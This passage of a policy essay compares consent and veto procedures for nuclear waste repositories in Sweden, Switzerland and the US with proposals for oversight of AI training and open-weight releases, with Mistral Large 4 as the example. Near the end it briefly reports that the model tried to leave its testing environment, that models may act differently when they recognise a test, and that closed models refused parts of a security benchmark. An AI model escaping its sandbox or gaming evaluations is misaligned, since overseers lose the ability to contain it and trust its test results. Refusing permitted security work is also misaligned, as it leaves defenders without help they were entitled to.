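A council may soon be the first to decide on spent fuel under the later veto, because the current licence does not cover waste from new plants. If a company proposes a second repository, the host council will have more evidence than Eurajoki's did, and the tunnels will probably already be built when it votes. The council could ask the company to agree to an earlier vote, before digging starts, but the company could refuse.

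## Local vetoes in Sweden, Switzerland and the United States

Under Finland's new Act, a host council votes when the developer is ready to apply for a construction licence. Sweden already holds its local vote at a similarly late stage. Östhammar's council decided on a spent fuel repository in October 2020, more than nine years after the developer filed its application. Switzerland gave a whole canton the deciding vote and later took it away. The United States let a governor object but allowed Congress to override the objection.

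### Storuman and Malå say no

In the early 1990s SKB, the Swedish waste company, wrote to every municipality in Sweden looking for volunteers and carried out feasibility studies in the north, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007). Voters in the northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå rejected further work in 1995 and 1997 respectively, and SKB looked elsewhere. *Slutförvaring av kärnavfall* (Nationelle samordnaren på kärnavfallsområdet, 1999), a report by the State's coordinator for nuclear waste, separates the municipalities that had refused from those where studies were continuing, namely Oskarshamn, Nyköping, Östhammar and Tierp.

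Neither referendum used the statutory veto, which applies when the Government is about to approve a particular facility, and SKB had not applied to build one. The votes were decisive because SKB had made siting voluntary, and it could respect them while it had other places to study. Opponents in Kuhmo and Äänekoski never got such a vote.

After Storuman, SKB turned to communities that already had nuclear facilities. It eventually chose Forsmark in Östhammar, which had three reactors and a repository for short-lived waste.

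### The court's doubts about the copper canister

SKB applied in March 2011 for permission to place about 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel at Forsmark, in 6,000 canisters some 500 metres down. That is almost twice the amount licensed at Olkiluoto, and the design is essentially the same. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) reviewed the application under the Nuclear Activities Act, and the Land and Environment Court at Nacka reviewed it under the Environmental Code, Sweden's general environmental law. The Government would then decide under both laws.

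The court held five weeks of hearings in the autumn of 2017, where environmental organisations and critical researchers could argue against SKB's case. The court and SSM both sent their opinions to the Government on 23 January 2018. SSM recommended a permit, with some details left for later review. The court agreed with SKB about the rock, the clay and the choice of site, but not about the canister.

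In Nacka District Court's *Statement of the Land and Environment Court* (2018), the judges and technical members unanimously listed five matters that might weaken the canister:

- corrosion of copper in water without oxygen, the reaction that Hultquist and Szakálos had proposed;
- pitting, in which sulphide eats into small spots on the metal;
- stress corrosion, in which sulphide helps to crack metal under load;
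- hydrogen embrittlement, which reduces the metal's strength;
- the effect of radiation from the fuel on pitting, cracking and embrittlement.

The court also thought that salt collecting in the canister holes, known as the sauna effect, might make the pitting and cracking worse.

The court compared the uncertainties raised anywhere in the case, including in the opponents' evidence, with those SKB had counted in its safety analysis. It was willing to accept some extra uncertainty because SKB's results lay well inside SSM's limit. But it found that the doubts about the canister were significant and that SKB had not fully counted them, so it could not conclude that the repository would stay within the limit.

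The court also held that SKB had to prove its case by the time of the Government's decision, without relying on research planned for later. This is almost the reverse of Finland's approach in 2000, when the Government approved Posiva's project on the understanding that the research would follow. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Swedish decision comes at a stage closer to Finland's construction licence. But even at the construction licence stage, STUK left some questions about the barriers to be settled before operation.

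In SKB's *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process*, managing director Eva Halldén conceded that the company had not fully answered the court's questions. In April 2019 SKB submitted new experiments and calculations, which included a form of pitting it had previously left out. Even with pessimistic assumptions about the clay, SKB still calculated a maximum dose over a million years of about a tenth of the level corresponding to SSM's limit.

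Two independent groups of corrosion experts reviewed the new material for SSM, and one reached more critical conclusions than the other. SSM then decided that SKB had answered the court satisfactorily. It thought copper might react with oxygen-free water, but too slowly to matter for a shell 50 millimetres thick.

The court had good reason to concentrate on the canister. SSM's limit corresponds to about a hundredth of the natural background dose. SSM estimates that if every canister stopped containing its fuel, an individual would receive a dose about equal to natural background, which is modest but roughly a hundred times the limit.

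### Östhammar's vote

Sweden's Environmental Code allows the Government to approve a repository only if the host municipality's council supports it. Oskarshamn, which would host the plant for sealing the canisters, agreed in June 2018. Östhammar's council met on 13 October 2020 with one item on the agenda.

Östhammar's council members were much better prepared than Eurajoki's had been. The municipality had taken part in the court hearings, and for 25 years it had run its own organisation to follow the project, with members from every party on the council and funding from the national nuclear waste fund. In the papers for the meeting, Östhammars kommun's *Kallelse och ärendelista* (2020), the municipal board described the municipality's politicians as very knowledgeable and the process as open.

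Besides money, Östhammar won a clarification of the law on long-term responsibility for the repository. The law had not made clear who would be responsible hundreds of years after closure, and the municipality refused to take that on. The court agreed that the law was unclear and wanted the question settled. Parliament clarified the State's responsibility in June 2020, and the board then considered this condition met. The veto probably helped, since the council had made long-term responsibility one of its main questions.

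SKB had recently dug up a long-running test containing copper parts at its underground laboratory, and a local environmental group asked the council not to vote until SSM had checked the results. Councillors questioned why they should decide before the Government had formally asked for their view. The vice mayor, Margareta Widén Berggren, answered that new research would always appear and that the municipality relied on SSM as the expert authority. According to Östhammars kommun, the council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7, with 3 abstentions.

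The request to wait was reasonable, but later evidence suggests that waiting would have changed little. SSM reviewed the test and found the work reliable. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, which advises the Government and had been more critical than SSM, concluded that the results added nothing new about how long the canisters would last. In September 2021, however, the Government asked for comments on two further studies, and the National Council said that one of them, on the canister's cast-iron core, showed a need for more research. The vote therefore came before all the evidence was available, even though it followed a full safety analysis, a regulator's review and a court opinion.

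Östhammar's experience supports the suspicion that a complete safety case would not have led Eurajoki's councillors to judge copper corrosion themselves. Östhammar had the evidence, time and money, and it still left the canister to the regulator, SSM. But unlike Eurajoki's councillors, Östhammar's had a court's written account of where the case was weak, so they knew what they were leaving to SSM.

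Their support also appears to have matched residents' opinion more closely than Eurajoki's did. The UK government's *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility* reports that 82% of those who answered that year's poll in Östhammar favoured SKB's plans, while the council's majority was 79% of the members present.

### The override, and the approval of 2022

The Government might have been able to go ahead without Östhammar's consent under an exception called the veto valve, in chapter 17, section 6 of the Environmental Code. According to the municipality's papers, the Government may approve a project despite a council's refusal if the project is exceptionally important to the country and no suitable alternative exists.

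The condition about alternatives is much easier to meet late in the process. In 1995, when SKB could study several other municipalities, a Government that wanted to force a repository on Storuman would have struggled to argue that no alternative existed. By 2020 SKB had spent nine years pursuing an application for one site, so the Government was probably best placed to use the valve when Östhammar voted. Since the council agreed, the Government never had to say whether the conditions were met, and it is impossible to tell how much the possibility of an override influenced the councillors.

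The Swedish Government approved the repository on 27 January 2022. In *Tillåtlighetsprövning enligt 17 kap. miljöbalken av anläggningar i ett sammanhängande system* (2022), it accepted SSM's view that SKB had dealt with the court's questions and that the remaining uncertainties had only a marginal effect on safety.

The National Council had doubted that later reviews would settle the outstanding questions about the canister, and wanted separate decisions on construction and operation. The Government replied that the Environmental Code required it to judge the whole project at once and that it could not postpone deciding on something as central as operation. It still expected SKB to continue research on copper, but described this mainly as a way to improve a method that was already safe enough.

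The Swedish Government's permit under the Nuclear Activities Act requires a step-by-step review by SSM, the radiation safety authority, which must approve the work before SKB, the nuclear waste company, can place any canisters. SSM expects to have better information by then about the rock at repository depth and about making canisters on an industrial scale. SSM will make this later safety judgement, and neither the Government nor the municipal council will vote on it.

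Östhammar had tried to secure a later vote. It stated that its support covered at most 12,000 tonnes, only fuel from Swedish reactors, and only SKB's present method. If changed circumstances required a new examination of the project, it wanted the council's approval to be required again, and it asked the Government for a condition protecting its role. The only special condition in the Government's decision under the Environmental Code requires SKB to meet the municipalities at least once a year to discuss local environmental matters. The nuclear permit requires SKB to follow its application and method, which limits the amount and type of waste, but the council did not get the right to approve the project again.

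Six environmental organisations challenged the approval, arguing among other things that SKB's environmental impact assessment was inadequate (Sveriges Domstolar, *Judgment in a case regarding judicial review*). Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court let the decisions stand (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen, 2023). The Land and Environment Court, which had expressed doubts about the canister six years earlier, granted the environmental permit on 24 October 2024 (Nacka District Court, *Mark- och miljödomstolen ger tillstånd till ett slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle*, 2024).

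### Wellenberg, where the village agreed and the canton refused

In the 1990s the Swiss waste organisations wanted to put low- and intermediate-level waste under the Wellenberg, a mountain in the small central canton of Nidwalden. This waste is less radioactive than spent fuel, but they planned to leave it in the rock permanently.

The canton's veto over the project came from mining law. A repository might interfere with future mining, so the developer needed a mining concession, which in Nidwalden only a popular vote could grant.

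In Wolfenschiessen, the siting village, 63% of voters accepted the company that would build the repository and 70% approved the local zoning change, according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*. The village was to receive 3.5 million francs a year for forty years, 140 million in all, and the canton's electricity company was to receive free power worth about the same, according to the yearbook *Année politique suisse*. This was far more than Eurajoki obtained.

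On 25 June 1995 the canton voted no in its first secret ballot of this kind. Lionel Eperon's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs* reports that 51.9% voted against the cantonal government's favourable position, in an advisory vote, and 52.5% against the concession. The federal nuclear safety division had already endorsed the choice of site.

In January 2001 the developers applied again, this time only for a concession for an exploratory tunnel, and the canton of Nidwalden voted on 22 September 2002. They had expected a limited test project to have a better chance, but 57.5% voted against it, according to Nuclear Engineering International, while voters in Wolfenschiessen were again in favour. Breaking the project into steps did not help in Nidwalden as it had in Finland, where Posiva could present each approval as permission to continue. Voters who had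 already rejected a repository possibly saw no reason to allow digging towards one.

The day after the vote, the lower house of the Swiss parliament decided to let cantons keep their veto, but the final law dropped it. Since the new nuclear legislation came into force in 2005, the federal authorities have selected sites through a Sectoral Plan, a planning procedure in which they compare regions across the country and consult the cantons and local people. The public's remaining check is a national referendum.

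Nidwalden voted again in 2011, when Wellenberg was one of six candidate regions. The canton had lost its veto, so the vote was only advisory, but nearly 80% still opposed a repository, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*. The result may not have mattered much, because the national waste organisation, Nagra, had by then rated Wellenberg as probably the least suitable of the six, according to Swissinfo's *Bern says yes to nuclear power plant*.

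The canton's refusal in 1995 is the best argument in these cases for a local veto. Without the veto, Switzerland might have built its repository at the site that its own specialists later ranked last. The refusal forced the developer to compare sites properly, whether or not the voters knew anything about the geology.

The new procedure has been slow. In 2011 officials expected to choose sites between about 2016 and 2018, but Nagra did not propose one until 2022. It proposed storing all the country's waste at Nördlich Lägern, near the German border, and applied for a general licence in 2024. The Government and Parliament still have to decide. Voters may then be able to reject the repository in a national vote, although cantons no longer can.

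### Nevada's objection to Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 allowed the governor of an American state to submit a notice of disapproval for a repository within its borders. The site would then be dropped unless a majority in each house of Congress approved it. In 1987 Congress amended the law so that the Department of Energy would study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

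In early 2002 the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, recommended the Yucca Mountain site after 12 years of study that had cost $6.8 billion, according to PBS (2002). President Bush accepted the recommendation on 15 February. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed it on 8 April, and Congress then had 90 legislative days to override the veto (American Institute of Physics, 2002).

The House voted 306 to 117 on 8 May to overrule him. The Senate followed on 9 July, and the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs Nevada Nuclear Waste Site* reports that it gave final approval by voice vote. The 60 to 39 count in many accounts comes from a procedural vote. Bush signed the resolution, US Congress' *Public Law 107–200* (2002), on 23 July.

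Congress overrode Nevada's veto before the Department of Energy had applied for a licence, so no regulator had yet ruled on a full safety case. In January 2002 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, a federal body that checks the department's science, had described the technical basis for the department's predictions as "weak to moderate". The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, quotes the board's words on its page *Yucca Mountain*. Finland's Parliament voted at a similar stage, when the Finnish regulator also wanted much more evidence, but the host municipality had agreed.

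Dario Herrera, a county official from the Las Vegas area, said after the Senate vote, "Today we lost a battle, but we will win the war". So far he has been right. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada became majority leader in 2007 and used the position against the project. The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the work. The override had removed Nevada's legal veto, but the state could still oppose the project in the Senate, in court and in later elections.

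### Consent-based siting in 2026

Yucca Mountain is still the repository named in American law, but an official quoted by Utility Dive said the energy secretary, Chris Wright, has made clear that he does not see it as the solution. After the project stopped, federal policy moved towards consent-based siting, in which the government looks for communities willing to host a facility. The Biden administration applied this approach to temporary storage of the fuel rather than disposal, and paid groups of universities and other organisations to discuss consent-based siting with communities. Their programme ended in March 2026 after a little over two years, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's CURIE website.

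The Trump administration now negotiates with states. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited them to express interest in hosting "nuclear lifecycle innovation campuses", which could combine fuel production, reactors, reprocessing and waste disposal. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Pitch to States Complicated by Spent Fuel Storage Ask* (2026) reports that industry insiders believed the department's real aim was to find a state willing to take spent fuel permanently, and that the other facilities were an incentive.

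Twenty-six states submitted proposals, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Energy Dept. Names 5 States For Possible Nuclear Waste Disposal*. In July 2026 Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho signed memorandums with the US Department of Energy. The department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* describes the memorandums as agreements to "continue exploring the opportunity" and the partnerships as voluntary.

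No state has therefore agreed to a repository. The factories and reactors included in the offer make it attractive, but they also make consent harder to interpret, because a state that signs to get a fuel plant has not necessarily accepted the waste. A governor's signature is also weak evidence that the people who would live beside the site agree. Local and higher-level opinion differed in Switzerland too, where Wolfenschiessen voted in favour and the canton of Nidwalden voted against.

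### How the vetoes compare

| | Finland, 2000 | Sweden, 2020 | Switzerland, 1995 and 2002 | United States, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before underground research, and 12 years before the safety case for construction | After a full safety analysis, the regulator's review and a court opinion | Before any exploratory tunnel | After 12 years of site studies, but before the licence application |
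| Override | None in the Act | By the Government, if the project is exceptionally important and no suitable alternative exists | None, until a new law removed the veto | By a majority in both houses of Congress |
| Who decided | Municipal council | Municipal council | The canton's voters | The governor, then Congress |
| Other sites | Three others studied, one named as a reserve, but only Olkiluoto in the application | Only Forsmark in the application | Only Wellenberg under discussion for this waste | None, by law since 1987 |
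| Result | Licensed to operate in 2026 | Environmental permit in 2024 | Project abandoned | Project halted |

Eurajoki and Östhammar both approved a repository, but Eurajoki voted early, with little evidence, and Östhammar voted late, with a great deal. The timing affected how well informed their consent was more than it affected the decision.

Overrides are harder to judge because only the United States used one. That case is good evidence that a legislature can override a refusal and still not get the repository, but weak evidence that overrides always fail. The Finnish veto is also less absolute than it looks in the table, because parliament can change it. The Swiss parliament removed the cantonal veto by ordinary law, and in 2026 Finland's parliament moved the municipal veto to a later stage.

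At Wellenberg, the result depended on who voted, as the village approved the same project that the canton rejected. The project offered most of its money and jobs to the people nearest the site, while the rest of the canton had fewer benefits and much the same worries. Finland asked only the municipality. Since most Finns who had an opinion in 2000 doubted that disposal in the bedrock was safe, a regional vote might well have gone against Posiva.

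The yes votes in Finland and Sweden came from councils, while the refusals in Storuman, Malå and Nidwalden came from referendums. Referendums can also produce a yes. Wolfenschiessen's voters approved the project, and Östhammar's poll suggests that its residents would have done so too.

In all four countries, the developer was considering only one site when the formal veto applied. A refusal at that point could stop the whole programme, and in Switzerland it did. The refusals in Storuman and Malå did much less damage because SKB could still consider other municipalities. Sweden got its repository site partly because municipalities could refuse early, when a refusal did little harm to anyone.

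### What research suggests about success

Repository programmes have faced technical as well as social obstacles. Doubts about copper held up the Swedish Government's decision for years, and Wellenberg's geology later counted against the site. People who work on repositories often say that the obstacles are social, and Nuclear Engineering International quotes one speaker, Engström, as saying that programmes have never failed because of the technical work. That claim is too strong, but Engström's other remark, "You cannot force a facility on anyone", fits Nevada well.

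*Technical safety vs. public involvement*, a 2010 case study of the failed Wellenberg project, traces a move from a technocratic approach, in which specialists choose a site and then defend it, to one with more cooperation and public participation. The Swiss Sectoral Plan followed that change. Participation has not yet produced a Swiss repository, so the case is better evidence of why the old approach failed than of whether the new one works.

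The Swedish history suggests that municipalities are more willing to host a repository when they already have a nuclear industry. SKB found its sites after it turned to municipalities that already had nuclear facilities. The Finnish surveys showed the same pattern. Within each country, all the candidates had the same veto, so it cannot explain why some were willing and others were not.

A municipality can accept a repository without having a nuclear plant, as Wolfenschiessen did, although it was offered a great deal of money. Kari's analysis of the 2008 survey showed that the plant does not fully explain acceptance in Eurajoki either.

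Trust in the authorities is another plausible cause. Eurajoki and Östhammar both left the question of long-term safety to the regulator, and Östhammar did so explicitly, after a court had disagreed with the regulator. But Nidwalden voted no although the federal safety division supported the site, so a regulator's approval is not enough if voters give it little weight.

The Finnish case does not show which of these causes mattered most, because Eurajoki had a binding veto, a trusted regulator and two reactors at the same time, and it said yes once. We cannot know what its council would have done without the veto, or how a municipality with the same veto but no reactors would have voted, because Posiva never put the decision to Kuhmo or Äänekoski. The veto may have made people more willing to listen because they knew they could refuse, or it may equally have been a formality in a town that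 would have accepted the repository anyway. The Swedish case does not separate the causes either, because Östhammar had the same three advantages.

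## Consent to irreversible AI decisions: what the Finnish procedure can and cannot supply

A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, cannot take them back, because anyone may already have copied them. This makes an open-weight release harder to reverse than sealing a repository, which a later generation could dig up. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have AI developers obtain agreement or submit to checks before they take risky steps, and they differ mainly over whose agreement counts.

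### What the AI proposals ask for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, launched the Statement on Superintelligence, the proposal closest to Eurajoki's vote. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work) until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right.

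The public would therefore consent to development before it begins, much as Eurajoki consented before Posiva went underground. But the Statement requires more evidence at that stage than Finland did. Scientific consensus on safety is closer to what STUK had to establish for the later licences than to the test of 2000, which required only that nobody had found an obstacle. Requiring this evidence first is more cautious, but it raises a problem that Posiva also faced, because Posiva could study the deep rock only by digging into it. If experiments on very capable systems are the only way to learn whether people can control them, a strict ban would also block the research that could justify lifting it. A workable ban would have to specify which research may continue, as the 2000 decision did for Onkalo.

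The Statement also leaves open who "the public" is and how anyone would know that it had agreed. A commenter on plex's (2025) forum repost of the text, *Statement on Superintelligence*, cited a poll in which 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or something close to that, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The figures suggest that many people want a say, but a poll is a poor way to give them one. Eurajoki's council vote may not have matched local opinion, but it had a date, a count and a text that opponents could challenge in court. OpenAI has used similarly open language. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as writing that any move to AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". The quoted passage does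 not identify who would make them.

OpenAI is more specific about consent inside the company. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Frontier models are the most capable ones, and reinforcement learning is training by reward.) It hopes that this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term much as STUK does, for an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI would apply safety cases earlier, to training. It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

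The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"). A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

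The dissenting report is a good idea that Finland lacked; in Sweden, a court did the same job. The veto is less impressive because everyone who holds it works for the applicant, as if Posiva's directors had held Eurajoki's vote. Internal vetoes can still have an effect. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company required a safety review, with internal and board oversight, before a model could advance to each next stage. This resembles the Finnish sequence of licences, but OpenAI grants its own approvals.

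The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). ARI (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter in which a coalition complained to President Trump that the framework for these reviews was confidential. The minutes of Eurajoki's Vuojoki working party were also secret, but residents could read STUK's assessment.

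On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. None of the four layers lets anyone outside the company refuse a decision.

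The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model, have the provider withdraw or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk, but it does not need a licence before release.

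| Proposal or rule | Who can refuse | What they can refuse | Stage | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure | Development of superintelligence | Before development | The ban stays |
| OpenAI's guidelines | Each senior reviewer at the company | A training run | Before and during training | The run waits |
| US order of June 2026 | Nobody; the government may test | Nothing | A month before release | Release goes ahead |
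| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | Nothing | Training and deployment | Release goes ahead |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | A model's presence on the EU market | Mainly after release | Release goes ahead |

The last column matters because a council that did nothing under the 1987 Act stopped the repository, while under the three government schemes in the table, an authority that is slow, understaffed or undecided lets the model through.

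### Mistral Large 4 through the Finnish steps

On 6 October 2026, the French company Mistral released its model Mistral Large 4 to customers through an API, a connection to a model that runs on the developer's own computers. On 29 October it published the weights on the download platform Hugging Face. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives the model's size as about a trillion parameters. Mistral promotes it for programming and for defending computer systems. The table shows how the procedure that Posiva had to complete would apply to this release.

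| Finnish step | Olkiluoto | Mistral Large 4 | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Posiva | Mistral, with no body to apply to | Partial |
| Object | Spent fuel from named reactors | One version of the weights | Partial |
| Limit | 4,000 tU at first, now 6,500 tU | Licence terms; no limit on the number of copies | Partial |
| Hearing | Report to every household and a public event | None required | None |
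| Regulator's first finding | STUK's preliminary safety assessment | Tests with governments and companies | Partial |
| Host's consent | Eurajoki's council | No host | None |
| Overall interest of society | The Government | Nobody had to decide | None |
| Ratification | Parliament | None | None |
| Expiry | 15 years to apply for a construction licence | None | None |
| Later licences | Construction and operation | API preview first; nothing after publication | Partial |
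| Periodic review | Within ten years of the operating licence | The Commission may act against the provider | Partial |
| Reopening | Plans and a cost estimate | Impossible | None |

The Mistral model was harder to define than a quantity of spent fuel. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that the published version was an upgrade of the one unveiled three weeks earlier. Posiva also changed its clay after approval, but STUK then checked the consequences. An approval for a model would need to identify one exact file and lapse if the developer trained it further, but it would still not bind anyone else. Under Mistral's licence, users may train the model further, though they need a separate commercial licence to offer it as a service to others. Further training can weaken any safeguards the reviewer had approved.

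The closest equivalent to STUK's first finding was a round of outside tests. Cybersecurity experts and government authorities were due to get a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions before Mistral published it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. That was sensible, since an attacker would try to remove the restrictions. CNA reports that the testing helped to improve performance, but a regulator's review has a different purpose, and the press reports of the release mention no verdict from any authority. The public safety figures come from Mistral, including its claim that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing open and closed models to understand their abilities, but not to rule on any one release.

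A regulator applying the Finnish precondition would have asked whether any known facts suggested that Mistral could not publish the weights safely. At least two might have. Mistral conceded that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted its safeguards. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, also said that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, though he added that the company had expected and prevented this. On a strict reading, the first fact might be enough to refuse permission. But Chinese open-weight models score higher than Mistral Large 4 on a general index of capability, and anyone can download those too. If the test is how much danger the release *adds*, the same facts count for much less. Finland never had to distinguish between these two readings under the 1987 Act, because no one else was about to bury similar fuel nearby.

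Of the Finnish rules, the ban on large commitments before Parliament's vote would probably have made the most difference in October 2026. Mistral promised on 6 October to publish the weights by the end of the month. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported at the time that publication would follow the completion of security tests, so the date was public before the results were in. Mistral could still delay the release, and it did miss its first target of 27 October by two days, but a reviewer who found a problem in the third week would have had to stop a launch that customers and investors already expected. A rule that no developer may announce a date for releasing weights before the review is over would be a small burden, and it would not require anyone to settle who represents the public.

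The API preview is the closest counterpart to the later licences. While a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can correct it, restrict it or switch it off. The preview is rather like the cooling pools, where spent fuel can wait while people debate where to put it. A Finnish-style procedure would put its last and strictest decision between the preview and the release of the weights, just as STUK inspects the repository while all the fuel is still at the surface.

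### Where the comparison fails

The municipal veto made sense because the burdens of a repository fall mostly on one place, and Eurajoki could weigh them against tax revenue and jobs. An AI model has no site, so no council can play the same role. Mistral's head office is in Paris, but Parisians face no greater risk from its models' weights than people in Lagos or Lima. Everyone is in the position of Eurajoki's neighbours, who would live with the result but had no vote.

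A municipality's refusal was tolerable in Finland and Sweden because the waste could go elsewhere, as it did when Storuman refused. An AI release has no site, so a developer that moves it to another country exposes the first country to almost the same risk. A local veto over a model therefore either fails, because the developer goes around it, or has to apply worldwide, which lets one body stop the project for everyone.

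The effects of these decisions also cross borders. Sweden's regulator could only comment on Posiva's application, which was enough because the likely harm to Sweden was tiny. The US accord does not cover Mistral, and the Commission's power over the EU market does not extend to someone running a model's weights on another continent.

Posiva received its operating licence 43 years after the site search began, whereas Mistral published its model 23 days after previewing it. Most of the Finnish delay came from site research and construction, which have no counterpart in software, so nobody should expect a model to wait for decades. The fairer comparison is with STUK's preliminary assessment, which took roughly half a year. The period requested in the American order is one month. Competitors could release several models in half a year, and even a month is longer than the 23 days Mistral took.

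Finland's first review could be short because a strong regulator would review the project again, whereas AI developers usually know their models better than any outside body does. Under the White House accord, each company works with an external auditor, but the auditors' approvals will be hard to compare without a common method.

AI reviewers are better placed in one respect, because a tester can run a model millions of times before release, whereas nobody can test a copper canister for ten thousand years. But the results may mislead, because a model, unlike the groundwater STUK assesses, may behave differently when it recognises a test. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks training teams to watch for this, according to 卜.

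The greatest difference is that Posiva will place its canisters one at a time over about a century, and STUK can stop it after any of them. An AI developer can release a whole model in an afternoon by uploading a file. Stock told CNA that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". The Commission could order Mistral to withdraw the model, and Hugging Face could delete the file, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

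IT之家 reports that, under its guidelines, OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects. Within one company, this is a reasonable counterpart to Finland's plan for reopening the repository. After an open-weight release, nobody could trace every use, because nobody has a list of the copies.

### Local votes on data centres

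The closest existing equivalent to Eurajoki's veto in AI is a local vote on a data centre, where companies train and run AI models. Councils in many countries can refuse land, planning permission or services for one. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre, after residents objected mainly to the water and electricity it would use. The developer went ahead with a revised plan on the same land, outside the city limits. Eurajoki's councillors had feared this kind of outcome in the 1990s.

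These votes concern land, water and power because those are the matters on which a council has legal authority and local knowledge. Residents see the pylons and pay the electricity bills. A planning application describes a building's size, noise, cooling and grid connection, but need not say which AI models will run inside. The owner may rent the computers to many customers, who can change what they run daily. A condition about a particular model would be out of date almost immediately, and a court might well find that the council had no authority to impose it.

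Eurajoki's council could leave the judgement of long-term safety to STUK, Finland's nuclear safety regulator. A council that approves a data centre has no such regulator to assess the AI models. It consents only to the building, so its vote should not count as public consent to the models produced there.

A veto over buildings could in principle slow AI development if enough places used it, since the largest training runs need very large amounts of power. But it would be crude, affecting hospitals' data and video streaming along with frontier models, and developers would move to wherever opposition was weakest. It is also no use once a model's weights are public. All the examples in Mistral's model card show Mistral Large 4 running on eight graphics processors, which fit in one server that can be installed without a council's permission.

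### For and against prior consent

The case for seeking consent first rests on irreversibility. If a developer can correct a mistake, society can let it try and hold it responsible afterwards, but if it can't, a refusal is useful only beforehand, preferably before the developer has announced its launch. People who will bear a risk also have some claim to be asked about it, whether or not they understand the technology. Östhammar's council left the question of copper corrosion to the regulator but still won a clearer law on long-term responsibility. A body with a say over AI releases might similarly get an answer on who pays if criminals use a downloaded model, which testing alone will not settle.

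The most obvious danger is that a single holdout could block a decision. Suppose a release needed the agreement of all 27 EU member states and each was independently 95% likely to agree. The chance of unanimity would be 0.95^27, or about 25%. The numbers are invented and real governments influence one another, but the calculation shows how easily multiple vetoes can block something that nearly everyone accepts. Posiva needed the consent of only one of several candidate municipalities, which is far easier to get. A majority vote would avoid the problem, as would a veto that a higher body can override, although Nevada's experience suggests that an override does not end the opposition.

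Delay also has drawbacks, some of them for safety. Mistral argues that defenders often need to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that the filters in closed models get in the way. ITPro reports the company's claim that its model solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, while two leading closed models scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. This is a vendor's comparison, and a model that scores well is equally useful to attackers. Holding back the weights for some months would not deprive most defenders of such a model, because they could use it through an API. The exceptions are organisations that cannot send their data to an outside company.

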